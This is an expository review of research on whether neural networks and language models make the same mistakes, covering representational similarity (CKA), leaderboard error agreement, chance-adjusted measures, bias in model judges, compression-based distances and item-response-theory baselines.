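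The researchers needed HANS to choose the reference copy, and a developer who didn't know about the word-overlap shortcut couldn't have done that. They warn that a copy with low accuracy would be a worse reference, because it may differ even more from other poor copies than from good ones. The experiment thus shows only that copies which follow the shortcut tend to look different from one that mostly avoids it, not that they look like each other.

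The other three results are much weaker. The copies in the antonym and number tests differed in pretraining as well as fine-tuning, and the paper suggests that this may have made the relevant differences harder to find. It also notes that accuracy varied less than on HANS, which would lower the correlation for any measure. The experiments don't separate these explanations.

### Counting shared features and shared mistakes

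Jiang, Baek and Kolter (2023) counted shared mistakes directly in *On the Joint Interaction of Models, Data, and Features*. They trained 20 copies of the image classifier ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Each copy learned from its own random selection of 45,000 images. The copies classified 84.5% of test images correctly on average.

Their measure of similarity is a count of matching features:

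1. Record the activations of each network's last hidden layer on the test images, and keep the 50 principal components with the highest variance. These were enough to preserve the network's accuracy.
2. Correlate every component of each network with every component of the others, across the images.
3. Treat two components as the same feature if their correlation is among the strongest 10%, ignoring its sign.
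4. For each pair of networks, count the features that both have.

This treats the 50 components equally, whereas a few high-variance ones can determine CKA. Jiang and colleagues measured shared mistakes by dividing the number that a pair of networks had in common by the average number that the two made.

Pairs of networks with many features in common always shared a substantial fraction of their mistakes, and the minimum fraction rose almost steadily with the number of common features. Pairs with few features in common varied much more, so having few in common did not guarantee that two networks shared few mistakes.

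Even the lowest values were above 35%. Two independent networks that are each wrong on 15.5% of images would have 15.5% of their mistakes in common, or less than 2% if their wrong answers also had to match. Every pair was therefore well above chance, including those with the fewest common features. Many of the same images will be difficult for networks with the same design and nearly the same training data, which would explain at least part of this.

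Jiang and colleagues also propose a simple model of feature learning that shows why networks that learn different features can still fail together. In this model, a network classifies an image correctly if it has learned at least one of the image's features, and guesses otherwise. Most images contain a few common features, while unusual images contain only rare ones. In their simulations, each class has 180 rare features, an unusual image contains ten of them, and a network learns three.

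Suppose two networks have learned three rare features each, with none in common. The chance that an unusual image contains none of those six is

$$\frac{\binom{174}{10}}{\binom{180}{10}} \approx 0.71$$

Both networks must then guess on 71% of the unusual images. With two classes and independent guesses, both are wrong on a quarter of those, or about 18% of all unusual images. These joint errors come from what neither network has learned, so counting the features they share can't reveal them. The model doesn't explain the floor, because it assumes that networks with common features tend to make the same guesses.

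The relationship was stronger when Jiang and colleagues compared more than 20 different architectures on the same dataset. Pairs with one to three features in common mostly had low rates of shared error, and pairs with many had high rates. The rates looked random for pairs with four to eleven.

Differences in accuracy may explain part of that stronger relationship. Like error correlation, this measure can't reach its usual maximum when two networks' error rates differ. For rates of 5% and 15%, it can't exceed 50%. A strong network and a weak one may also share fewer features. Comparing only networks of similar accuracy would remove this effect.

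### Language models on problems they fail

Several of these networks are small by current standards. In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang (2026) studied language models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. Most of their results come from the 91 pairs formed by 14 instruction-tuned models, the largest of which has 14 billion parameters. The models answered 800 problems, 200 each on mathematics, science, common misconceptions and everyday situations. Usama and Chang computed CKA from each model's activations at the last token of the problem, before the model began its answer.

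Average similarity was higher on the problems that most models got wrong:

| Problems | Average CKA |
|---|---|
| Hard: at most 4 of the 14 models right | 0.897 |
| Easy: at least 10 of the 14 models right | 0.830 |
| Both models in the pair wrong | 0.959 |
| One right and one wrong | 0.935 |
| Both right | 0.897 |

The last three rows are averages over the models' middle layers, so their values are not directly comparable with those in the first two. When Usama and Chang included two larger models, LLaMA-3.1-70B and Qwen-2.5-72B, the difference between hard and easy problems persisted, with values of 0.901 for hard problems and 0.839 for easy ones.

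The result depends on the subject. Similarity was higher on hard problems than on easy ones by 0.110 in science and 0.084 for common misconceptions, but by only 0.007 for everyday situations. In mathematics, similarity was lower on hard problems, with a CKA of 0.76 compared with 0.89 on easy ones. Usama and Chang suggest that arithmetic has few correct methods, so models that succeed must work alike. They acknowledge that they proposed this explanation after seeing the result and that it needs independent testing.

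Similarity also depended on the layer. Usama and Chang divided each model at the first layer where a linear probe could predict better than chance whether the model would get the problem right. Average CKA was 0.875 in the layers before that point and 0.274 in the layers after it. The models represent a problem similarly at first and then diverge as they approach an answer. Their answers could still be the same, since networks can compute the same function with very different representations.

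Average similarity, measured by CKA, was 0.951 on problems where a pair of models gave different answers and 0.906 where they gave the same answer, so high similarity did not predict that two models would give the same wrong answer.

### What else could raise the scores

Usama and Chang argue that the result in the first table row arises because language models spread their attention over more of the text on hard problems, so that each model's particular way of processing it matters less. This is a less specific claim than that the models reason in the same mistaken way. In six models, attention was more spread out on problems that fewer models solved, with correlations of 0.41 to 0.48 in absolute value. But their measure of spread, the entropy of the attention weights, can also rise with the length of a problem. Attention divided equally over 50 tokens has an entropy of 3.9, compared with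 5.3 over 200 tokens. If hard problems tend to be longer, length could explain some of the correlation.

The 14 models had an average CKA of 0.864 with random weights and 0.612 after training. A high score between two language models may therefore come mostly from their shared transformer design rather than from what they learned.

Some of that 0.864 may come from the small-sample bias of ordinary CKA. By Murphy and colleagues' approximation, two layers of 4,096 neurons with completely unrelated activations would score 0.84 on 800 inputs. But this bias can't be the whole explanation, because untrained models also shared more nearest neighbours than trained ones (0.592 against 0.435), and unrelated models would share almost none.

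The same bias affects comparisons between groups of different sizes, but it has little effect here because the groups were close in size, with 201 hard problems and 224 easy ones. Under the same approximation, that difference changes the score of pure noise by about 0.005, much less than the observed gap of 0.067. Nearest-neighbour overlap was also higher on hard problems, at 0.645 compared with 0.584 on easy ones.

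In a separate check on four models without instruction tuning, CKA was 0.962 on 173 problems that all four got wrong and 0.827 on 100 that all four got right. The bias would favour the smaller, easier group, so it can't have produced that gap. (The paper gives the gap as 0.117, although its own averages differ by 0.135.)

The comparison between "both wrong" and "both right" is less reliable, because the sizes of those groups vary between pairs of models and CKA is more inflated on smaller groups. The two most accurate of the 14 models can both be wrong on at most 233 of the 800 problems, while the two least accurate must both be wrong on at least 381. For layers of 4,096 neurons, noise would give a CKA of 0.95 on 233 inputs and 0.91 on 381. That difference is about half the difference between "both wrong" and "both right". The inflation is usually smaller for trained networks than for noise,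 but debiased CKA on groups of equal size would be a better test.

Mixing subjects can also raise CKA. If the hard group contains two kinds of problem with very different formats, nearly any two models will each represent the two kinds differently, and this shared distinction raises their CKA. The results for individual subjects avoid this problem, but the difference was clearly in the reported direction for only two of the four subjects.

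### Failed inputs and failing pairs

Even if similarity really is higher on failed inputs, the more similar pairs of models need not be the ones that fail together most. The first claim compares groups of inputs for the same pairs, and the second compares pairs. In this invented example, three models each get 30% of problems wrong:

| Pair | CKA on hard problems | CKA on easy problems | Joint failure rate |
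|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.93 | 0.86 | 10% |
| A and C | 0.90 | 0.83 | 15% |
| B and C | 0.87 | 0.80 | 20% |

Every pair is more similar on hard problems, and the averages are close to those that Usama and Chang report. But the most similar pair has the lowest joint failure rate. A developer who chose the two least similar models so that one could back up the other would get the pair with the highest joint failure rate.

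Usama and Chang report averages over pairs of models and do not test whether pairs with higher CKA fail together more often. They still advise against choosing ensemble models by low CKA and recommend comparing outputs instead. That advice may be sound, but their experiments don't show that CKA is unrelated to joint failure across pairs.

Another of their results bears more directly on shared failure. They trained a probe to predict from one model's activations whether that model would be right, then applied it to another model. The probe was correct 66% of the time, compared with 62.9% for always predicting the more common outcome, so one model's internal signs of success or failure carried over to the other but improved prediction only slightly. Removing the corresponding directions from a model's activations changed between 1.5% and 5.5% of its answers, depending on which problems they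 tested.

### Comparing pairs of language models

Potter, Eisape and colleagues (2026) compared pairs of models in *Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction*, but they studied cooperation and creativity rather than errors. They tested all 276 pairings of 23 open-weight language models from eight families, including each model with itself. The pairs played four games that reward cooperation, including one in which a model gives a one-word hint and its partner tries to guess the secret word. They also completed four creative tasks, such as writing a haiku after brainstorming together.

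For each pair, Potter and colleagues calculated CKA on text unrelated to the games, then estimated

$$Y_{AB} = \alpha + \beta\,\mathrm{CKA}_{AB} + u_A + v_B + \epsilon_{AB}$$

where $Y_{AB}$ is the result of the game. The terms $u_A$ and $v_B$ allow for the possibility that some models do well with any partner. The slope $\beta$ then estimates the effect of similarity after accounting for those individual differences.

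More similar pairs cooperated better. In the guessing game, the predicted number of correct guesses was 66% higher for the most similar pair than for the least similar. More similar pairs also produced less varied creative work. These relationships remained after the researchers accounted for whether the two models were identical, came from the same family, used the same tokeniser (the program that splits text into units) or differed in size.

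The experiment shows that a similarity score from one set of texts can predict how two language models behave together on a different task. It doesn't follow that the score predicts joint failure. Two models might guess each other's hints because they associate the same words, and still have different weaknesses in science or law.

A version of the same regression could test the connection with errors. The outcome would be the logarithm of the joint failure rate:

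$$\log j_{AB} = \alpha + \beta\,\mathrm{CKA}_{AB} + u_A + u_B + \epsilon_{AB}$$

If models failed independently, $\log j_{AB}$ would equal $\log e_A + \log e_B$, and the terms for the individual models would account for both error rates. A positive $\beta$ would then mean that more similar pairs have a higher lift, not just that inaccurate models resemble one another.

There is also some evidence that adversarial prompts, written to make a model misbehave, transfer more often between models with similar representations.

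### Conditions for a useful score

The clearest results for image networks come from the last hidden layer, where only one linear step remains before the answer. Klabunde and colleagues chose that layer because they could use a network's predictions to confirm that the layer had picked up the shortcut. In Usama and Chang's study, the difference between hard and easy problems was absent from roughly the first 40% of layers and largest near the end. But Potter and colleagues found that similarity in the first third of layers best predicted cooperation and creativity. The right layer to compare therefore depends on what the score is meant to predict, and an average over all layers can hide the relevant differences.

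A similarity measure that does well in general may do badly at detecting shortcuts. Across all of ReSi's tests, CKA ranked first for language, eighth for images and eleventh for graphs, but only thirteenth for shortcuts in the BERT example. In the HANS experiment, it came last of the three main measures. Developers who can train a few reference networks with and without a known shortcut can check which measure separates the two groups before applying it to other networks. A measure that passes this check may still miss a different shortcut.

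ReSi's shortcut test required knowing the shortcut, because it used inputs where the shortcut and the label varied separately. The HANS experiment found a moderate correlation using ordinary text, but it needed HANS to choose the reference model. The choice of text mattered little for cooperation, where Potter and colleagues found similar effects with encyclopaedia articles, two sets of mathematics problems and a set of questions about common misconceptions.

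Internal similarity tracked behaviour best among networks with the same design and much the same training, such as the HANS models, which shared a pretrained checkpoint. The exception was Jiang and colleagues' experiment, where the relationship was stronger across architectures. Belonging to the same family is not a reliable substitute for a similarity score, since the lowest CKA among Potter and colleagues' 276 pairs, 0.106, was between two sizes of Gemma 3. None of these experiments measured whether CKA predicts joint failure across pairs of language models from different developers, which matters most to someone choosing a backup model. If they have labelled test questions, comparing the models' answers is more direct.

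## How often language models make the same mistakes

Leaderboards test many language models on the same questions, and some publish every answer. Researchers can use these answers to compare the mistakes of thousands of pairs of models without access to the models' internals. Their choice of measure affects the results, including whether more accurate models appear to make more similar mistakes.

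### Choosing the same wrong answer

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) analysed models' multiple-choice answers from two leaderboards. The leaderboard from Hugging Face, a site that hosts open models, provided answers to 12,032 questions, most with ten options. HELM, a Stanford leaderboard that also covers proprietary models, provided answers to 14,042 questions with four options.

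For each pair of models, the researchers took the questions that both got wrong and calculated how often the two had chosen the same wrong option. The result is the share of joint failures that are same-answer errors. If both models chose at random among the wrong options, this share would be

$$\sum_k p_k\,\frac{1}{k-1}$$

where $p_k$ is the fraction of questions with $k$ options.

| | Hugging Face | HELM |
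|---|---|---|
| Models | 349 | 71 |
| Pairs of models | 60,726 | 2,485 |
| Agreement expected by chance | 12.7% | 33.3% |
| Average agreement when both are wrong | 42.3% | 60% |
| Pairs above chance | 100% | 97.5% |

A system that treats disagreement as a warning sign would therefore miss about 60% of a typical HELM pair's joint failures.

The chance rate assumes that all wrong options are equally likely to be chosen. Suppose that any model that gets a four-option question wrong picks one wrong option 70% of the time and each of the other two 15% of the time. Two models that choose independently would then give the same wrong answer on 53.5% of the questions they both miss. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that some wrong answers may be closer to correct than others and that their measure does not account for this.

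The measure also does not show how often two models fail together. A pair that fails together on 1% of questions can have the same score as a pair that does so on 30%.

On HELM, Google's text-unicorn@001 and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 were both wrong on about 22% of the questions, and on 99.87% of those they gave the same wrong answer. They gave different answers on only about four of these roughly 3,100 joint failures. Two Llama models that share a language model gave the same wrong answer on 97% of their joint failures. Kim and colleagues know of no publicly stated relationship between the Google and Writer models. A common base model would explain the match, but the answers alone can't establish that the two models share one.

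### Accuracy, developer and architecture

Kim and colleagues used a regression to find which pairs of models agree most when both are wrong. On the Hugging Face data, agreement was 6.6 percentage points higher for models from the same developer and 7.6 points higher for models with the same base architecture. Models of similar size also agreed more. On HELM, where data on architecture and size were not consistently available, a shared developer added 2.2 points.

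More accurate models also agreed more, but the size of this effect depends on the measure. The study's appendix repeats the regression with a different denominator, the number of questions that at least one of the two models got wrong. The table shows both regressions' predictions for models from different developers and, on Hugging Face, with different architectures. "Strong" and "weak" mean one standard deviation above and below the average accuracy.

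| Pair | Hugging Face, both wrong | Hugging Face, at least one wrong | HELM, both wrong | HELM, at least one wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two strong models | 45% | 26% | 74% | 32% |
| Two average models | 40% | 24% | 60% | 24% |
| Two weak models | 39% | 26% | 52% | 23% |
| One strong, one weak | 38% | 22% | 58% | 20% |

On HELM, strong models agree more than weak ones by either measure. On Hugging Face, two strong models agree no more than two weak ones once the measure includes questions that only one model in the pair got wrong. Models of similar accuracy still agree more there than a strong and a weak one. This is partly a result of how the measure is defined, because a weak model gets many questions wrong that a strong one gets right, and each of these lowers the agreement rate.

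The broader denominator is more informative for choosing a backup model because it includes the questions on which one model could have corrected the other. The reported standard errors, at most 0.003 on the Hugging Face data, are probably too small because the 60,726 pairs come from only 349 models and are not independent.

### Adding probabilities to error consistency

Goel and colleagues designed a measure that distinguishes between different wrong answers and also uses the probabilities that models assign to each option. They call it *Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement* (CAPA). It has the same form as error consistency, which divides the agreement beyond chance by the most that could occur:

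$$\kappa_p = \frac{c^p_{obs} - c^p_{exp}}{1 - c^p_{exp}}$$

Both terms have new definitions. The observed agreement is the probability that the two models would choose the same option if each picked at random according to its own probabilities. For a test set of $n$ questions,

$$c^p_{obs} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{x}\sum_{i} p_A(i \mid x)\,p_B(i \mid x)$$

where $p_A(i \mid x)$ is the probability that model A assigns to option $i$ of question $x$. The expected agreement is

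$$c^p_{exp} = \bar{p}_A\,\bar{p}_B + (1-\bar{p}_A)(1-\bar{p}_B)\,\overline{\left(\frac{1}{k-1}\right)}$$

Here $\bar{p}_A$ is the average probability that model A assigns to the correct option, and the last factor is the average chance that two random wrong answers match.

CAPA takes into account whether two models give the same wrong answers. For example, two models might each answer 90% of 1,000 four-option questions correctly, with both right on 819 and both wrong on 19. If each model puts all its probability on one option per question, their CAPA is 0.13 when all 19 pairs of wrong answers match and 0.03 when none do. Their error consistency is 0.10 whatever the wrong answers are.

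An example from Goel and colleagues shows the effect of the probabilities. Two models answer two questions, each with two options.

| | Model 1's probabilities | Model 2's probabilities | Correct option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question 1 | 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.7 and 0.3 | first |
| Question 2 | 0.8 and 0.2 | 0.6 and 0.4 | second |

Both models favour the first option each time, so both are right on question 1 and wrong on question 2, and error consistency is 1. For CAPA, the observed agreement is

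$$\tfrac{1}{2}(0.9\times0.7 + 0.1\times0.3 + 0.8\times0.6 + 0.2\times0.4) = 0.61$$

Each model gives the correct option an average probability of 0.55, so the expected agreement is $0.55^2 + 0.45^2 = 0.505$. CAPA is therefore $0.105/0.495$, or 0.21.

The lower value reflects the models' uncertainty as well as the difference between them. Comparing model 1 with an exact copy of itself gives a CAPA of only 0.49. Two pairs of models that give identical answers can therefore have different scores because one pair is more confident, so a change in CAPA from one generation of models to the next is harder to interpret.

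### Similarity and capability

Goel and colleagues calculated CAPA for 130 models from the Hugging Face leaderboard. They divided the models into five groups by accuracy and averaged each model's similarity to the models in its group that came from other developers. Comparing only models from different developers reduces the chance that a high score comes from one model being a modified copy of another.

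More accurate models were more similar. The trend appeared in all 14 subjects of MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult exam-style questions, and in most of the reasoning tasks in BIG-Bench Hard. It also appeared with a version of CAPA that ignores probabilities, so growing confidence can't fully explain it. Jensen–Shannon divergence showed no clear trend, but that measure doesn't correct for accuracy.

The increase was steeper among models fine-tuned to follow instructions. A small comparison of models with about 7 or 8 billion parameters points the same way:

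| Pair | Before instruction tuning | After instruction tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon3 transformer and Llama 3.1 | 0.04 | 0.17 |
| Falcon3 Mamba and Llama 3.1 | 0.02 | 0.07 |
| Falcon3 Mamba and Falcon3 transformer | 0.06 | 0.11 |

Before instruction tuning, the two Falcon models were more similar to each other than either was to Llama, even though one is a transformer and the other uses Mamba, an alternative design. After tuning, the Falcon transformer was closest to Llama. Goel and colleagues suggest this may be because developers use similar data for instruction tuning. Tuning could also raise CAPA by making the models more confident, and comparing a few pairs of models isn't enough to separate these effects.

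### When one model marks another

Developers often use one model to grade another's answers, and a judge that makes the same mistake as the model it grades will mark that mistake as correct. Kim and colleagues studied a simple version in which the judge's own answers serve as the answer key. A model's measured accuracy then exceeds its true accuracy by

$$P(\text{same wrong answer}) - P(\text{model right, judge wrong})$$

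Suppose a judge grades a model by comparing the model's answers with its own. The judge is right on 800 of 1,000 questions and the model on 600. Both are wrong on 140 questions, and on 84 of these they give the same wrong answer, which the judge marks as correct. The judge also marks the model wrong on the 60 questions that only the model gets right. The model's measured accuracy is therefore 62.4%, although its true accuracy is 60%.

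A model that is more accurate than the judge can lose far more than this. Suppose it answers 900 of 1,000 questions correctly, including 130 that the judge gets wrong, and shares 42 wrong answers with the judge. The judge would then score it at 81.2% instead of 90%. In the leaderboard results, judges underrated models more accurate than themselves and overrated less accurate ones, especially those from the same developer.

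To test judges, Goel and colleagues had 39 models write answers to 8,707 MMLU-Pro questions without seeing the options. Nine judges then marked each answer right or wrong without a reference answer. The researchers calculated CAPA from the multiple-choice versions of the same questions.

Judges gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84. Part of this correlation is legitimate, because accurate models deserve higher marks and also tend to be more similar to accurate judges. After controlling for the graded model's accuracy, the correlations were between 0.35 and 0.65, and all nine were statistically significant. For example, Qwen2.5-72B judged 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B correct, and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. On the multiple-choice questions, however, Qwen2.5-7B was right 41% of the time and Llama-3.1-70B 51%.

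Goel and colleagues call this *affinity bias*, after recruiters' tendency to favour candidates like themselves. But the judge may accept a similar model's false answer because it would give the same answer, even if it has no preference for similar models. The accuracy control is also imperfect, because it uses the multiple-choice results instead of the written answers that the judges marked.

### Learning from a supervisor with different mistakes

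Differences between models can also help one learn from another. In *weak-to-strong training*, a larger student model learns from labels produced by a smaller supervisor that has already been fine-tuned for the task. Goel and colleagues tried this with 12 pairs of models on 15 language tasks.

| Model | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Student before training | 75.1% |
| Supervisor | 79.2% |
| Student trained on the supervisor's labels | 82.5% |
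| Student trained on correct labels | 86.3% |

Students improved more on tasks where they had been less similar to their supervisors. The correlation between similarity and improvement was −0.85, but it shrank to −0.35 after the researchers controlled for the accuracy gap between the two models. Much of the raw correlation therefore reflects how much more accurate the supervisor was to begin with.

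The test answers give more direct evidence that students picked up knowledge from their supervisors. On questions that the supervisor got right but a student trained on correct labels got wrong, students trained on the supervisor's labels were right 42.2% of the time. On questions that both the supervisor and the student trained on correct labels got wrong, students trained on the supervisor's labels were right about 12% of the time. Retraining a model on a different random sample changes about 11% of its predictions, so the 12% may be mostly chance.

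### Predicting shared errors from ordinary text

All the similarity scores above come from questions with known answers. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) asked whether ordinary text could predict which models would make the same mistakes. They gave 38 models 100 open-ended prompts, collected 50 answers to each prompt from each model, and compared the answers using a file-compression program.

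Compression shortens a text by exploiting its patterns. If two texts have patterns in common, compressing them together takes less space than compressing them separately. *Normalised compression distance* (NCD) measures how little the texts share:

$$\mathrm{NCD}(x,y) = \frac{C(xy) - \min\{C(x),C(y)\}}{\max\{C(x),C(y)\}}$$

where $C(x)$ is the compressed length of text $x$, and $xy$ is the two texts joined together. If the texts take 400 and 500 bytes separately and 700 together, the distance is $(700-400)/500 = 0.6$. If they had nothing in common, they would take 900 bytes together and the distance would be 1.

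This distance also depends on how often each text uses each character. To separate that from the order of the characters, Tieman and Markou made 20 shuffled copies of every answer. The shuffling kept the same bytes (the units in which computers store text) but destroyed their order. The researchers then:

1. calculated the distances between the shuffled answers;
2. used a separate regression for each prompt to predict the real distances from the shuffled ones;
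3. subtracted the predictions and averaged what was left over all the prompts.

A positive result means two models' texts differ more in ordering than expected from their byte frequencies. The paper interprets this as a sign that different processes generated the texts, though the measure uses only the output.

For comparison, Tieman and Markou calculated *semantic distance*. They converted each answer into a vector that represents its meaning and measured how far apart the two models' vectors were.

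They then tested the models on ten benchmarks, asking each question five times. They measured shared failure as how often two models gave the same wrong answer, among cases where at least one was wrong, corrected for chance. The correction uses the other 36 models to estimate how tempting each wrong answer is, which is better than assuming they are all equally tempting. But the correction treats the two models' failures as independent of each other, so differences in question difficulty can still raise the score.

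The table shows rank correlations with shared failure, averaged over the benchmarks, with 95% intervals in brackets. The accuracy controls are the two models' average accuracy and the gap between their accuracies.

| Distance | Accuracy controlled | Accuracy and the other distance controlled |
|---|---|---|
| Compression, after subtracting the shuffled part | −0.148 (−0.245 to −0.050) | −0.216 (−0.309 to −0.122) |
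| Semantic | −0.019 (−0.108 to 0.070) | 0.160 (0.074 to 0.246) |

Pairs of models whose texts differed more by the compression measure shared fewer failures, while semantic distance alone barely predicted shared failures. The average shared-failure score was 0.167 in the fifth of pairs with the lowest compression distance and 0.086 in the fifth with the highest. When pairs were ranked by semantic distance instead, the corresponding scores were 0.141 and 0.139.

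This result is promising for anyone who wants to screen pairs of models with little effort, but a correlation of −0.216 accounts for only about 5% of the variation left after the controls. The two distances also have a rank correlation of 0.789, so the last column of the table covers only the fairly small part of each that the other doesn't explain. The positive value for semantic distance is therefore not evidence that models whose answers differ more in meaning fail together more often.

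The compression estimate was negative on all ten benchmarks, but its interval excluded zero on only four. The ten results also aren't independent, because they use the same 38 models and the same distances between them. The overall interval accounts for variation between benchmarks but not for how the estimate might change with other models.

The result also depends on choices in the analysis. Before subtracting the shuffled part, greater compression distance went with slightly *more* shared failure (0.101), and the researchers cite this reversal as a reason for using the adjusted measure. Without the semantic control, the estimate was −0.143 when they controlled for accuracy using ranks, but only −0.026 when they used a straight-line adjustment for raw accuracy. A test on new models, with these choices fixed in advance, would be more convincing. Tieman and Markou leave open whether choosing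 more distant models improves a system's performance.

### Errors measured against the same reference

For forecasts and ratings, researchers correlate the size and direction of models' errors, because there is no wrong option for two models to share. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for probabilities on 568 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. An error is the forecast minus the outcome, which is 1 for yes and 0 for no.

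The three pairs of models had error correlations of 0.82, 0.75 and 0.74, with a mean of 0.77. The mean was 0.78 after excluding 154 questions whose answers the models may have seen in training. Spiro concludes that the three models are barely more informative than one.

The study has no chance baseline, however, and even unrelated forecasters would get a high correlation, because both errors subtract the same outcome. Two forecasters who always say 50% have a correlation of 1. More generally, if two sets of forecasts are unrelated to each other and to the outcomes, and both have variance $v$, the correlation between their errors is

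$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(o)}{\mathrm{Var}(o) + v}$$

where $o$ is the outcome. With equal numbers of yes and no outcomes and forecasts with a standard deviation of 0.2, this is 0.86, higher than the value in the study. The three models were better than uninformative forecasters, so 0.86 isn't the right baseline for them, but 0.77 on its own is poor evidence of a shared bias. Spiro compares it with typical values of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters, which come from earlier research and not from these questions. A fairer test would correlate the forecasts separately for questions that resolved yes and questions that resolved no, since the outcome is constant within each group.

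Spiro also looked for a source of the models' biases. On questions resolved before the release of ChatGPT, Metaculus users and the models tended to overestimate probabilities on the same topics, with a correlation of 0.87. This would make sense if the models had learned human biases from their training text. But the comparison covers only five topics. On questions resolved after the release, the correlation was −0.28, though the change was not statistically significant.

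The résumé experiment by Kim and colleagues has a similar problem. Twenty models rated how well 60 résumés fitted 30 job descriptions, and the researchers rated 450 of the combinations themselves. They defined a model's error as its rating minus the human rating. For two models of average accuracy from different developers, the errors had a correlation of about 0.65. But an unusual human rating counts as an error for every model at once. If the human ratings contained as much random variation as the models' ratings, this alone would produce a correlation of 0.5 between two models whose own errors were unrelated. Kim and colleagues caution that such ratings are subjective.

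A simulation based on the same résumés avoids this problem by using only the models' rankings. Each firm interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same job. If 20 firms ranked applicants at random, 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When the firms used different language models, about 20% got none. Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable for the job, so the result shows that the models agree, but not necessarily that they make the same mistakes.

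In a second simulation, each firm could hire one person. Firms did best with the latest model from each developer, even though those models were more correlated with each other than randomly selected models were. The gain in accuracy outweighed the loss of diversity.

### Why the errors are shared

None of these studies tested how changing models' training affects their shared mistakes, so they can't show why two models make the same mistake. The 6.6 points that Kim and colleagues attribute to a shared developer could come from common training data, similar fine-tuning or one model learning from another's outputs. Goel and colleagues note that a causal test would need a way to make a model less similar to others without making it less capable, which is an unsolved problem. Question difficulty could also explain shared mistakes.

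Some apparent mistakes may be correct answers that the benchmark marks as wrong. Suppose the answer key is wrong on 20 questions and two models give the true answer to all of them. The models also both fail on 180 other questions, giving the same wrong answer on a third of them. They then agree on 80 of 200 apparent joint failures, or 40%. A more accurate pair with 30 genuine joint failures and the same one-third agreement on them would agree on 30 of 50, or 60%. Agreement rises with accuracy here because errors in the key make up a larger share of the apparent joint failures.

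A shared shortcut would make models agree on wrong answers, but so would dozens of unrelated misconceptions that the models share, and the agreement rate doesn't distinguish between the two. Goel and colleagues broke the results down by subject, but this would not expose a misleading cue that appears in a few questions of every subject.

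## Whether hard questions explain the shared mistakes

Two otherwise unrelated models will fail together more often than their accuracies predict if some questions are harder than others, as Eckhardt and Lee showed for software. Suppose half the questions on a test are easy and half are hard. Two models each correctly answer 95% of the easy questions and 45% of the hard ones, and their results are independent within each half. Each model is then right on 70% of the test. They fail together on 15.25% of questions, compared with the 9% predicted from their accuracies alone, and their error consistency is 0.30.

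Jo and colleagues object that hard questions could explain some of the shared mistakes found by Kim and colleagues and Goel and colleagues. Both studies measure agreement against a *null model*, an assumed account of how much models would agree if they were independent. Goel and colleagues assume that an independent model correctly answers a uniformly random subset of the questions, so it is as likely to miss the easiest question as the hardest. Kim and colleagues don't adjust their chance rate for difficulty either. When Jo and colleagues added question difficulty to the null model, much of the excess agreement disappeared.

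### Ability, difficulty and discrimination

They estimated difficulty with *item response theory* (IRT), a method from psychological and educational testing. The simplest version, the Rasch model, gives each test-taker $j$ an ability $\theta_j$ and each question $i$ a difficulty $b_i$. The probability of a right answer depends on the gap between them:

$$P(\text{model } j \text{ is right on question } i) = \sigma(\theta_j - b_i), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

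A language model has an even chance on a question whose difficulty equals its ability. The two-parameter version multiplies the gap by the question's *discrimination* $a_i$, which sets how sharply the chance of success rises around that point:

$$P(\text{model } j \text{ is right on question } i) = \sigma\big(a_i(\theta_j - b_i)\big)$$

| Question | Model with ability 1 | Model with ability 3 |
|---|---|---|
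| Difficulty 0, discrimination 1 | 73% | 95% |
| Difficulty 2, discrimination 1 | 27% | 73% |
| Difficulty 2, discrimination 3 | 5% | 95% |

The last two questions are equally difficult, but the last one separates the two models much better. Real questions also differ in how well they separate models, a property called discrimination. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026), which counts a safe response as a right answer, reports that discrimination varied about tenfold within each of eight benchmarks.

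The procedure estimates how hard each question is from the table of right and wrong answers alone. It searches for the abilities, difficulties and discriminations that make that table most probable. A question's difficulty is therefore relative to the models that took the test. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) raises this as an objection to using raw failure rates, and adds that accurate estimates require models with a wide range of ability. But models that vary widely in ability may still have similar weaknesses, since weak and strong models may share a shortcut.

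### The correlation that remains

Jo and colleagues use a slightly different curve, $\Phi(a_i\theta_j + d_i)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution and a higher $d_i$ means an easier question. They then measure how far two models agree beyond what the fitted curve predicts:

1. For every model and question, calculate the fitted probability of a right answer.
2. Subtract it from the actual result, coded as 1 for right and 0 for wrong. The difference is the residual.
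3. Subtract each model's average residual, so that a general tendency to over- or underpredict that model drops out.
4. Correlate the two models' residuals across all questions.

A positive *residual correlation* means that the two models do better than predicted, or worse, on the same questions. In the example with easy and hard halves, a null model that uses only the accuracies predicts a 70% chance of a correct answer on every question, which leaves a residual correlation of 0.30. If the null model uses the difficulties, it predicts 95% on the easy half and 45% on the hard half, and the residual correlation is zero.

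### Adding difficulty to the leaderboard data

In their first experiment, Jo and colleagues used the same two leaderboards as Kim and colleagues. Their HELM data had 72 models and 14,042 questions, and their Hugging Face data had 451 models and 11,994 harder questions. To track which wrong answers the models gave, they treated each pair of question and answer option as a separate item, which made 56,168 items for HELM. A model succeeds on an item if the option is right and the model chooses it, or if the option is wrong and the model doesn't choose it.

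They compared four null models: the baselines of the two earlier studies, and two item response theory (IRT) models, one with the same difficulty for every item and one with varying difficulty. Large positive correlations remained under the first three. Correlations were much smaller under the IRT model with varying difficulty, and some pairs of models went from strongly positive to slightly negative. The results were much the same when they scored each question simply as right or wrong.

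This shows that an accuracy-only baseline can't separate the effect of questions that are hard for both models from the effect of a more specific link between them. The result is weaker evidence that no such link exists, for two reasons.

One limitation of the richer null model is that its items include the wrong options. If a shortcut leads most models to choose option C, the fitted values will describe C only as an option that is hard to avoid. Unlike Kim and colleagues' chance rate, the richer null model allows some wrong options to attract more answers than others, but it can't distinguish an option that would attract anyone from one that attracts only models with a particular shortcut.

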